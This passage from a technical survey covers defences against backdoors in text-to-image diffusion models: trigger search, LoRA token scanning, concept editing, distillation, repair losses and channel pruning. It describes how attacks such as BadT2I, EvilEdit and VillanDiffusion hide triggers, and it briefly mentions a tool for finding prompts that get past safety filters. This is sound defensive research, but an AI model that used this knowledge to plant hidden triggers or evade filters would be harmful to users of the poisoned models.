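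The search fails more often when the trigger words are separated. If a trigger consists of two words at random positions among eight, the first cut puts them in different halves 57% of the time, and the search then discards a correct detection. When both halves fail, a more careful version could delete one word at a time from the last text that worked, which would take up to eight more pictures for an eight-token prompt.

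The type of target matters too. If a trigger turns dogs into cats, the half of the prompt containing the trigger may not mention a dog, so there is nothing to swap. If the target is a patch, it would still appear, but the rest of the picture would change with the missing words. In the *BlackMirror* measurements, triggered pictures that shared a patch or a swapped object had average similarities of about 0.76, well below T2IShield's cutoff. Wang and colleagues tested only two attacks, so their F1 doesn't show how well the search works on such targets.

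The search can also flag a clean prompt. "A dog" and "a dog on some grass" may produce pictures similar enough to match, and the search would then identify "dog" as the trigger. Before acting on a result, the operator should put the word in several unrelated prompts and check whether the same unrequested content appears.

### Replacing words that carry little meaning

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for trigger words by replacing one token at a time and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Its detector, NDDL, learns from harmless prompts how the model's attention, latents and predicted noise normally change between denoising steps. A prompt's score S measures how far its changes depart from what NDDL predicts. If replacing a token makes the score fall sharply, the token probably belongs to the trigger.

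The replacements are common words with little meaning, such as "the", "of", "some" and "with". Even these can disturb the score, so NDDL first tries each replacement v on harmless prompts and measures the average change:

B(v) = E|S(p with token i replaced by v) − S(p)|

It keeps only the words for which B(v) is small. For each token i in the suspicious prompt, it then computes

C_i = S(p) − median over v of S(p with token i replaced by v)

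and marks the token if C_i exceeds a cutoff set on harmless prompts. In the invented example below, the prompt is "a cool car near trees", the trigger is "cool car", the original score is 0.90 and the cutoff is 0.20.

| Token replaced | Score with "the" | Score with "of" | Score with "some" | Median | Fall in score, C_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| car | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
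| near | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| trees | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The method finds both trigger words because removing either one switches off the backdoor, and their positions in the prompt don't matter. Using the median also keeps one odd replacement, such as "some" in the first row, from hiding a trigger word.

Li, Liu and colleagues measure exact trigger recovery, the share of triggered prompts in which a method identifies every trigger token. The first three columns of results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

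| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL | NDDL on Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Whole sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% | 84.3% |

NaviT2I tests words one at a time, so it can also use its detection scores to locate the trigger. NDDL does only about two points better on short triggers, but the gap is wider on models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. NDDL recovered 87.5% of triggers on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87.1% on PixArt-α, compared with 75.5% and 78.2% for NaviT2I.

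The T2IShield column is puzzling because a search that returns one token can't recover every token of a sentence. Li, Liu and colleagues must have changed the published settings, so we can learn little about the original search from the comparison.

Sentence triggers are the hardest to find for every method in the table. The sentence trigger in this test was "I like this photo.", and replacing "this" with "the" hardly changes it. If the backdoor still activates after that change, the score stays high and NDDL misses the word. "This" is also on the list of replacements, so one of the substitutions may replace the word with itself.

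Replacing words one by one takes a lot of computation. With nine replacements per token, a ten-token prompt needs 90 partial generations. NDDL detects best in steps 16 to 30 of 50, so if each generation runs to step 30, the total is 2,700 steps, as many as 54 finished pictures take. The binary search needs at most eight finished pictures for the same prompt.

### Triggers that are not words

IBA's trigger is a sentence structure. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) explains that the attacker takes sentences with this structure, swaps, adds or deletes words, and trains the model to treat the altered sentences as harmless. Half of a triggering sentence resembles these altered sentences, so the binary search will probably classify the prompt as a false alarm. Replacing a word may also break the structure, and if this is true of many different words, a method like NDDL would mark much of the sentence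 without revealing the pattern. To find the pattern, an operator would have to compare the grammar of many flagged prompts.

A prompt's meaning can also act as a trigger. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* trains on many paraphrases of one scene, which change the wording and switch between active and passive voice but keep the same subject, action, object and setting. Half a prompt would usually lack some of these elements. Word replacement might identify "dog" and "beach" in one prompt, but blocking those words would miss a paraphrase with "puppy" and "shore".

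### Searching without a suspicious prompt

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens. Generating one picture for each would take eight days on the GPU Wang and colleagues used, at the 14 seconds per picture they measured. That is practical for an important model, but somebody would then have to judge the pictures without knowing the backdoor's target, and a backdoor that turns dogs into cats would stay hidden unless the test prompts mentioned a dog. There are about 2.4 billion pairs of tokens, too many to try them all.

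A defender looking for a trigger in the starting noise can avoid this kind of enumeration by following gradients, because noise values vary continuously. Prompts are made of discrete tokens. The encoder looks up a vector e_w for each token w, and a defender can use the gradient to improve that vector, but the improved vector usually doesn't belong to any token. Truong and colleagues describe this obstacle in their 2024 survey. They add that an attacker can place a text trigger before, after or instead of other words, and they list text-trigger inversion as an open problem.

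One way around the obstacle is to optimise a free vector v in place of a token's vector and afterwards choose the nearest real token:

w* = argmax over w of (v·e_w)/(‖v‖·‖e_w‖)

The last step, replacing the vector found by the search with the nearest token, can lose the result. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the search found (0.8, 0.6). The first token is nearer, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the model might respond to it quite differently than to the vector the search found. For a trigger of several tokens, the defender would have to search for several vectors at once and guess how many.

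The bigger difficulty is choosing what to optimise. P4D, a tool for finding prompts that get past a model's safety measures, starts from a prompt c that describes forbidden content and looks for a different prompt c′ that makes the network predict the same noise. Roughly, it minimises

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c′)‖²

A defender could use this method if they guessed the target, but ordinary descriptions of the target would satisfy the formula as well as the trigger does. Otherwise, they could search for a vector that produces similar pictures from different starting noise. That would suit fixed-image backdoors, but a clean model also draws a famous painting much the same way each time.

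A vector that produces a suspicious picture is weak evidence of a backdoor. Textual Inversion works by adding such a vector to an otherwise unchanged model, so a clean model can also produce unusual content when given a suitable vector. A recovered vector could still help repair the model, but investigators can't search a log of prompts for it unless it can be mapped back to words.

No published work appears to have recovered an image generator's text trigger by optimising vectors in this way. In April 2026, Li and colleagues, who developed SET, still called the large number of possible triggers a major difficulty for defences that examine a whole text-to-image model.

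### Scanning the vocabulary of a LoRA

Researchers have made more progress on LoRA (low-rank adaptation) files, which store a small change ΔW to a base model's weights instead of a complete model. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) cite a Hugging Face survey of 10,000 shared image-generation models, more than 70% of which were LoRAs. Because the file contains only the change, a defender can measure how strongly that change affects every token without generating any images.

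Liu and Zhang explain why a trigger should stand out. Each backdoor training example changes a cross-attention weight matrix in proportion to δ_i·hᵀ, where h is the trigger's text vector and δ_i is the gradient at the layer's output. The trigger's vector stays similar from prompt to prompt, so the changes add up along its average direction h̄, and the response to any token w is approximately

‖ΔW·h(w)‖ ≈ η·‖Σ_i δ_i‖·|h̄·h(w)|

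with η the learning rate. Suppose η·‖Σ_i δ_i‖ is 2. A trigger token with h̄·h(w) = 0.9 gives a response of 1.8, and an unrelated token with 0.2 gives 0.4. TokenScanner multiplies the responses of the key and value matrices, so if both behave this way, the scores are 3.24 and 0.16. It places each token in four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and takes the median score over templates and layers. If the LoRA also changes the text encoder, TokenScanner scores each token by how far the LoRA moves its text vector.

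To judge the whole file, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest U-Net scores by the sum of the 20 highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all 20 scores are equal, and 0.63 if five tokens score 10 and the next fifteen score 2. For the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the highest single score. It then ranks both results against those of harmless LoRAs that change the same parts of the model, and flags a file that reaches roughly the top 10%.

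In a test on 840 backdoored and 840 popular public LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method caught 96.55% of the backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the others. A scan takes 0.4 seconds for the U-Net and 3.4 seconds with the text encoder. A trigger token ranked first in 89.4% of all backdoored files and among the top five in 99.4%.

| Attack, as a LoRA | Files flagged | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in the top five |
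|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object target | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style target | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common word | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, both versions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, Liu and Zhang gave two other detectors prompts that already contained the trigger. NaviT2I picked out a trigger token in 67.4% of cases. The detector from *Fine-Grained Prompt Screening*, which checks whether the cross-attention of object words fits their meaning, picked one out in 78.7%. Both rates fell below 8% when PoisonLoRA used a common word as the trigger.

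The ranking gives candidates to test, not the exact trigger. Liu and Zhang count finding any token of a longer trigger as a success. They also found that similar words and fragments of the trigger often score highly and set off the backdoor, so "fashionable" may appear on the list when the trigger is "fashion". Clean LoRAs often have an advertised activation word, which also produces a strong response. The defender should generate pictures with the top five candidates and look most closely at words that the creator never mentioned. This step also removes false alarms, which, as in prompt screening, would far outnumber true detections if backdoored files are rare.

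The signal also weakens when the trigger appears in a smaller share of the training prompts. On other model architectures, the default settings failed for the trigger "pass=9071" because more than 900 neighbouring tokens had raised scores. Increasing the number of top tokens from five to 1,000 restored detection, but a defender who didn't know the trigger would have had little reason to choose 1,000.

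While TokenScanner looks at single tokens, *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) searches whole prompts. An evolutionary search repeatedly alters candidate prompts and keeps those that align best with the directions the LoRA changed, still without generating images. The method then generates images for only the few best prompts and checks that they resemble one another and differ from the base model's. It looks for any hidden concept, harmful or not, so it would need to be tested separately on backdoors.

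A defender can obtain ΔW for a complete model by subtracting the weights of the clean model it came from. Liu and Zhang used this subtraction to score the tokens of given prompts, and their detector's AUROC averaged 99.3% over 15 attack settings, including 99.9% on EvilEdit. They ran vocabulary scans only on LoRAs. On a complete model, the difference would also contain every legitimate change the developer made, and a defender can't compute it if the developer never released the original weights.

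## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

A service can block a known trigger before it reaches the model, but the backdoor stays in the weights, and a near-copy of the trigger may still activate it. Discarding the model removes the backdoor but also everything useful the model has learned. The remaining option is to repair the model by training or editing its weights until it treats the trigger as ordinary input. The defender starts from a candidate trigger found by searching the starting noise or a flagged prompt.

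### Elijah's repair loss

Elijah repairs a model with a noise trigger by training the network to respond to triggered noise as it does to clean noise. The simplest loss would compare the network's own two outputs, ‖M(ε + τ) − M(ε)‖, where M is the denoising network, ε is clean starting noise and τ is the recovered trigger. Training could shrink this loss by changing either output, but only changing the triggered output repairs the model. In the earlier one-pixel example for BadDiffusion, with a trigger value of 0.8 and a noise value of 1.2, the network returns 1.6 with the trigger and 1.2 without it. Lowering the 1.6 to 1.2 disables the backdoor, whereas raising the 1.2 to 1.6 would make the network respond to clean noise as if it contained the trigger.

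An and colleagues rule out the bad solution by copying the network before training and freezing the copy, M_f. The repaired network must match the copy's output on clean noise:

L_trigger = E‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖

In the example, the value to match is now fixed at 1.2. The same weights also produce the clean output, however, so correcting one can disturb the other. Another term holds the clean output in place:

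L_clean = E‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖

L_clean starts at zero and grows if the network's predictions on clean noise drift from the copy's. Both terms use only step T, where denoising begins, as in Elijah's trigger search. Each update therefore needs just three network calls.

These two terms seem to work very quickly. On a BadDiffusion model with a stop sign as the trigger, 20 updates were enough to stop the attacker's trigger from producing the target. But the backdoor was still there. When An and colleagues ran their trigger search again on the repaired model, they found a different pattern that also produced the target. This is probably because the two terms change the network's behaviour only at step T and only around one pattern, while the later denoising steps still lead towards the target.

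More updates might remove the rest, but An and colleagues warn that this could also badly damage the model's ordinary pictures, so they instead add L_train, the standard diffusion training loss on clean images, which covers every denoising step. The complete repair minimises L_trigger + L_clean + L_train with equal weights, and it reduced the ASR to zero within five epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which uses L_train alone, left the ASR close to 100%.

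This explanation does not easily account for TrojDiff, whose network already predicts plain noise when the trigger is present. In the idealised case, L_trigger would therefore be zero before the repair began, yet An and colleagues report that the repair removes TrojDiff's backdoors. The idealised case leaves out TrojDiff's blending factor, which may create an error for L_trigger to correct.

L_train needs clean images. An and colleagues first used 10% of the original training data, which a firm that downloaded the model may not have. They then had the backdoored model generate the same number of images from clean noise and used those instead. The ASR curves for real and generated images overlapped, and FID changed in a similar way. Someone defending a classifier can't do this, because a classifier can't generate its own training images.

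### What Elijah's repair costs in image quality

An and colleagues report each result as a relative change from the backdoored model. A −100% change in ASR means the trigger no longer works, and a positive change in FID means worse pictures.

| Attack | Model | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | −100% | +10% |
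| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Score network (NCSN), CIFAR-10 | −96% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, faces | −100% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | −100% | +17% |

FID rose by 3% on average, or by 8.5% if the latent diffusion models are excluded. Among the eleven fast samplers, the increase ranged from 14% to 25%. An and colleagues attribute the larger increases to bigger models and noise arrays in one case and to models that are sensitive to training on small datasets in the others.

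The repair also removed the backdoor in every model of the two smaller series, which varied the trigger size and the poisoned share of the training data. FID rose by 2% to 11% across the trigger sizes, and its change ranged from −11% to +20% across the poisoned shares. The changes did not grow steadily with either quantity, so some may be random variation between models.

### Editing the trigger's meaning

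When the trigger is in the prompt, a defender can try to change what the model associates with it. Wang and colleagues do this in T2IShield by treating the trigger as a concept and giving it the meaning of an empty prompt. The prompt "a dog" followed by the trigger should then produce a picture of a dog. They tried two methods that other researchers had built to update or erase ordinary concepts.

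Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, wanted to correct outdated facts, such as which person a model draws as the president. Their method changes one matrix W in one layer of the text encoder. They treat the matrix as a memory that turns a word's key vector k into a value vector Wk. To give the key k* a new value v*, they replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

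C is the sum of k·kᵀ over the keys of ordinary text, which Arad and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. For any key k, the edit changes the output by

(v* − W·k*) · (kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For the trigger, the fraction on the right is 1, so its output becomes exactly v*. For other words, the change depends on how closely their keys align with the trigger's. C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along directions that ordinary words use often.

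In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number of each value represents ordinary content and the second represents the attacker's content. W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so ordinary text mostly uses the first direction. The trigger's key is (1, 1), its value is (1, 2), and the new value is (1, 0).

The change needed is (1, 0) − (1, 2) = (0, −2). C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 1.25, so Λ is (0, −2)/1.25 = (0, −1.6). The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (−0.4, 0.4).

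| Word | Key | Value before | Value after the edit | Value after an edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Common word | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −0.8) | (2, −2) |
| Rare word | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 1) |

The edit removes the attacker's content from the trigger but also changes the other two words. Using C reduces the damage to the common word and increases the damage to the rare one. Real keys have thousands of values instead of two, so most unrelated words have much less in common with the trigger and change less.

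Arad and colleagues compute k* by averaging the key of the subject's last token over several prompts. They search for a vector v* that brings the encoder's summary of the edited prompt close to its summary of a chosen replacement prompt and keeps it far from its summaries of unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues use the empty prompt as the replacement. The edit changes 0.24% of the model's parameters.

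The other method, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces and Wang and colleagues call UCE, edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. For a set E of text vectors to change and a set P to preserve, it minimises

Σ_{i∈E} ‖W·c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

Here c is a text vector and v* is the output it should produce. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new matrix without any training. In the example above, with the common word on the preserve list, UCE would leave that word's value unchanged but change the rare word's from (0, 2) to (0, 0), because nothing on the list protects it.

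### The 99% figure

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 16 triggers, with 100 triggered prompts for each. They also measured the CLIP similarity between each repaired picture and the picture the prompt gives without the trigger. The numbers below are averages of their results over the eight triggers of each attack.

| Attack | Measure | Before repair | After UCE | After ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
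| Rickrolling | ASR | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | Similarity to the normal picture | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | ASR | 99% | 41% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | Similarity to the normal picture | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Over all 16 triggers, ReFACT reduced the ASR from 97% to 1%, which is the basis for the claim that T2IShield invalidates 99% of poisoned samples. These results apply only after the defender has correctly identified the trigger, but one correct identification is enough because the edit then applies to every later prompt with the same trigger.

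ASR alone is a poor measure of a repair. UCE stopped all eight Rickrolling triggers, but it damaged the images, leaving them hardly closer to normal than before. On VillanDiffusion, it had no effect on the triggers "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty". Wang and colleagues suggest that meaningless tokens are easier to edit in the text encoder than in cross-attention. ReFACT takes about 63 seconds per edit, compared with 5 for UCE.

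These measurements don't cover two problems with ReFACT. First, Arad and colleagues found that editing "cat" also changed "kitten". This is useful for updating a fact, but giving a real word such as "kitty" an empty meaning could weaken prompts about cats in general. Wang and colleagues measured only prompts that contained a trigger. Second, VillanDiffusion puts its backdoor in the denoising network. ReFACT leaves it there and changes only the vectors that reach the network. If someone later replaced the edited text encoder with a standard copy, the trigger would probably work again.

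### Distilling the model's own clean behaviour

*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Both start as copies of the same backdoored model. The teacher receives a clean prompt, the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added, and training changes the student's denoising network until its response matches the teacher's. As in Elijah, the teacher has to stay fixed, because otherwise training could move both responses to the attacker's target.

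Training compares two things. L_pred is the mean squared error between the teacher's and the student's predicted noise. L_attn is the mean squared error between their cross-attention maps, averaged over all tokens. The full loss is

L = (1 − α)·L_pred + α·L_attn

An α of 0.5 worked best, removing the backdoor on all 50 test prompts. Setting α = 1, which trains on attention alone, did not remove it on any of them. Attention maps show where each word affects the image but not what it adds there, so matching them can't replace matching the predictions.

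The teacher's prompt lacks the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it and the researchers had to make one. They tried random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which reduces that attention to zero; and the map of a random word placed where the trigger would be.

The experiments used two BadT2I backdoors planted in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one that stamps a patch in the corner of the picture and one that turns the picture black and white. They also used 10,000 captioned photographs, and distillation ran for 75 epochs. People then judged the pictures generated from 100 triggered prompts. The table also gives CLIP-IQA, a score for how good a picture looks (higher is better).

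| Repair | Patch removed | CLIP-IQA, patch model | Style removed | CLIP-IQA, style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning on original images with triggered prompts | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Concept Erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Distillation, predictions only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| Distillation, random-noise map | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
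| Distillation, black map | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| Distillation, random-word map | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

The paper's main results, removal rates of 100% for patches and 93% for styles, come from two different versions of the method. A defender who doesn't know the target would sensibly choose the black map, which left an ASR of 2% for the patch and 7% for the style. With only 100 prompts, even a perfect score is compatible with a true ASR of about 3%. The three-point gap between the black map and plain distillation on styles could easily be chance.

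Image quality, as measured by CLIP-IQA, was higher after the repair than before it. Part of the gain may come from the patch no longer being there. The score also does not measure whether the model still draws what it would have drawn without the backdoor. Plain distillation scored higher than the random-noise version on the patch model, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that plain distillation's pictures differed noticeably from the originals, while the attention term kept them similar. An earlier method by the same group, in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025), limits its updates to the part of the latent that the trigger affects. It also removed the patch in every test, on more than 100 images.

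The method suits triggers that carry no meaning. With EvilEdit's "beautiful dog", deleting the trigger also removes the dog from the prompt, so the defender would have to give the teacher a substitute such as "lovely dog". Backdoors in the text encoder are harder to remove this way because distillation changes only the denoising network. In Rickrolling the Artist, the encoder turns a triggered prompt into the ordinary vectors for another description. If those vectors mean "a cat", distillation would teach a clean denoising network to draw something else whenever it receives them, even when a user asks for a cat without the trigger.

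### Backdoor Sentinel's repair

To repair a model, *Backdoor Sentinel* needs a prompt that contains the trigger, but the defender doesn't need to know which words form the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt by adding scenery or objects before and after it, without changing the original text. For each version, the suspect model generates a poisoned image and a separate reference model generates a normal one. The defender checks a few of the reference images by eye. The reference model can have other backdoors as long as it behaves normally on this prompt.

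Training uses the same noise ε to blur both pictures to step t, which gives x_ref,t and x_poison,t, and combines two terms:

L_ref = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖²

L_decouple = cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

The total loss is L_ref + 0.1·L_decouple. L_ref is ordinary diffusion training on the normal picture, so the model learns to associate the triggered prompt with it. L_decouple lowers the cosine similarity between the model's noise predictions for the normal picture and the attacker's picture. A perfect denoiser would return ε for both, giving a cosine of 1. Because L_ref keeps the prediction for the normal picture correct, lowering the cosine makes the model worse at denoising the attacker's picture under that prompt. For a patch backdoor, most of the attacker's picture is ordinary content, which may explain the paper's prediction that this term will reduce image quality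 somewhat.

The repair trains only on the range of denoising steps in which the detector found jumps in the predicted noise. This was the first 20% of steps for both BadT2I attacks, and the first 60% for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth version of the personalisation attack. The repair uses 50 updates with two examples each, so the model sees each of the 100 prompts about once. This takes about three minutes on one A100 GPU.

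*Backdoor Sentinel* compares its repair with the two editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table shows the ASR.

| Attack | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | *Backdoor Sentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, zero-width space | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth) | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 2% |
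| Average | 84.9% | 48.5% | 23.2% | 1.5% |

ReFACT almost eliminated the one-token trigger, in line with T2IShield's results, but did poorly on the longer ones, probably in part because it edits the key of a single token and the rest of a longer trigger still reaches the denoising network. UCE scored 0.6% on EvilEdit, but its edit gave "beautiful dog" the meaning of an empty prompt, which removed the dog as well as the attacker's zebra. On triggered prompts, the FID against pictures from the clean reference model was 116 after UCE and 60 after *Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair.

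FID on clean prompts, measured against the same reference model, shows what each repair costs the ordinary user.

| Attack | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | *Backdoor Sentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, zero-width space | 39.3 | 39.4 | 128.5 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 36.3 | 36.8 | 112.4 | 44.4 |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth) | 54.8 | 54.8 | 73.3 | 35.1 |
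| Average | 42.9 | 43.0 | 90.2 | 42.4 |

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, FID improved by almost 20 points on the personalisation attack but worsened on the other three by an average of about six points, or 15%, so the average over all four barely changed. The attacker's fine-tuning had probably damaged the personalised model, and training on reference pictures undid some of that damage. If a backdoored model is otherwise in good condition, the defender should expect FID to worsen by about 15%.

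Ablations support both parts of the method. The average ASR after the repair was 39.2% without L_decouple and 29.7% with updates spread over all denoising steps. On the BadT2I sentence trigger, spreading them over all steps meant that it took 200 updates to bring the ASR down to 0.3%, and the clean FID was then 50.6 instead of 46.6. When prompts repeated BadT2I's zero-width space up to five times, only about 0.1% of the repaired models' pictures showed the target.

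On the larger model SDXL, the repair left an ASR of 0% for both BadT2I attacks, 2.5% for personalisation and 5.5% for EvilEdit. The reference pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the reference model can be older and smaller than the one being repaired. The defender's own fine-tuning is a greater concern, because the 100 reference pictures will not reflect it. If a company has trained its model to draw its products in a house style, the repair may weaken that style for similar prompts.

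### When the recovered trigger is inexact

Elijah's repair can work with a trigger that looks wrong, as long as it activates the backdoor. An and colleagues' results came mostly from triggers that differed from the attacker's. If the recovered trigger doesn't activate the backdoor, L_trigger corrects the network's response to a pattern that the attacker never uses, and the rest of the loss is close to the fine-tuning that failed by itself. An and colleagues report complete removal for VillanDiffusion's latent diffusion models, but Jiang and colleagues got no working trigger from Elijah on such models, which casts some doubt on that result. The repair can use a trigger found by any method, so a defender can take one from a stronger method such as PureDiffusion and check that it produces the target before starting the repair.

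Editing the wrong word is more harmful. If the defender in the two-dimensional example mistook the common word, with key (2, 0), for the trigger and gave it the value (1, 0), the edited matrix would have the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The real trigger's value would change from (1, 2) to (0.5, 2), which keeps all of the attacker's content and loses half of the ordinary content. The common word would also lose its meaning. A defender can detect this mistake by generating a few pictures with the suspected trigger after the edit, but only if the test prompts also contain the real trigger.

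Distillation appears to work even when the defender knows only part of the trigger. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues planted a patch backdoor with the trigger "New Trigger" and repaired the model as if they knew only one of the two words. Using only "New" removed the backdoor in 99% of test pictures and using only "Trigger" removed it in 95%, compared with 100% for the full phrase. This result covers one two-word trigger and one type of target, so results might differ for a long sentence. The repair also teaches the model to ignore whichever word the defender supplies. This is harmless for a nonsense word, but a model that ignores "new" may draw the wrong thing for "a new car", and CLIP-IQA would not reveal the error.

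The equivalent mistake with *Backdoor Sentinel* is to start from a prompt that was flagged by a false alarm and contains no trigger. The two models then generate similar images, and the repair's updates weaken the model's ability to denoise normal images. Comparing the two sets of images before training would expose the error. If the trigger is invisible, such as a zero-width space, a language model that rewrites the prompt can drop it without anyone noticing. The defender can avoid this by asking the language model only for the additional text and using a program to join it to the original prompt.

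## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Concept editing, distillation and Elijah's repair all need a trigger, or at least a prompt that contains one. A defender who has neither could keep training the model on clean images and hope that it forgets the backdoor, remove part of the network or, in a text-to-image model, replace the text encoder with a trusted copy.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

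An and colleagues found when testing Elijah that fine-tuning on clean data alone leaves a noise backdoor working. They fine-tuned three BadDiffusion models with different trigger-target pairs on 10% of the clean data, and the attack success rate was still close to 100% after 40 epochs. BadT2I's patch backdoor also survived ordinary fine-tuning.

A small example shows why. Suppose a network computes the output u·p + v·q, where p measures the ordinary content of the input, q measures the trigger, and u and v are weights. A clean input has p = 1 and q = 0.01, a triggered input has p = 1 and q = 1, and the correct output is 1 for both. The attacker has set u to 1 and v to 3. Training on squared error changes v in proportion to

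2·(output − 1)·q

On clean inputs the error is only 0.03 and q is only 0.01, so v hardly moves.

| Stage | u | v | Output on clean input | Output on triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.03 | 4.00 |
| After training on clean inputs | 0.97 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.97 |
| After training on clean and triggered inputs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Clean training corrects the small error by adjusting u and leaves the backdoor in place. Real clean inputs differ slightly in q, so training would eventually reduce v, but roughly 10,000 times more slowly than it adjusts u. A noise trigger is an extreme case, because ordinary noise almost never resembles a long trigger. The attacker has also trained the network to do well on clean inputs, so there is little error to correct.

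Fine-tuning can work when the training data contains the trigger, and it mostly worked in the distillation experiments by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, a much shorter run of 50 updates that paired normal pictures with triggered prompts was less effective, leaving an ASR of 43.9% for BadT2I's zero-width space, 54.4% for its sentence trigger, 18.7% for EvilEdit and 39.6% for the DreamBooth attack.

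Training on clean data might therefore weaken a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary phrase. If a company's data includes photographs of dogs captioned "beautiful dog", each one trains the model against EvilEdit's link between that phrase and a zebra. The defender can't count on this, because the phrase may be rare in the data, and a trigger that is an invisible character will almost certainly be absent.

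### Pruning the channels that respond to a trigger

Diff-Cleanse, by Jiang and colleagues, removes the parts of the network that the backdoor uses. It needs an estimate of the trigger, which it finds through its own search, so it isn't a repair for a completely unknown trigger. But the estimate can be poor, and the comparison method in the same experiments uses no trigger.

The search looks for a pattern that makes the generated pictures alike. Its main loss is

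1 − average cosine similarity between the pictures' CLIP vectors

and a second term uses the pictures' entropy to rule out natural triggers. The search treats the picture as if it changed in direct proportion to the starting noise, and so avoids sending gradients back through every denoising step. On CIFAR-10 models it took between two and eight and a half minutes on a V100 GPU.

Diff-Cleanse then scores every channel. A channel is a group of weights in a convolutional layer that together produce one of the layer's output maps. Setting a weight θ to zero changes the loss by roughly the size of θ times its gradient, so the score of channel i is

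I_i = Σ_k |θ_ik · Σ_t ∂L_t/∂θ_ik|

Here θ_ik is the channel's k-th weight and L_t is the squared error of the predicted noise at step t. For example, a channel with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and gradients 0.4 and 1.5 has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues sum the gradients over only the noisiest 5% of steps, which saves time, and the results hardly changed when they varied the range.

They compute each score twice, once on noised clean images and once with the estimated trigger added. The attacker's schedule for the trigger is unknown, so they assume its weight rises linearly from almost 0 to 1. Over the steps they use, this weight is at least 0.95, close to the 0.99 or more that BadDiffusion uses there, so the assumption has little effect. They prune the channels whose scores rise most when the trigger is added, taking the same percentage from every layer.

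The baseline, Diff-Pruning, was designed to make diffusion models smaller. It removes the channels that matter least for clean pictures. The two rules choose differently in this invented example:

| Channel | Score on clean input | Score with the trigger | Difference | Removed first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Neither |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Diff-Cleanse |
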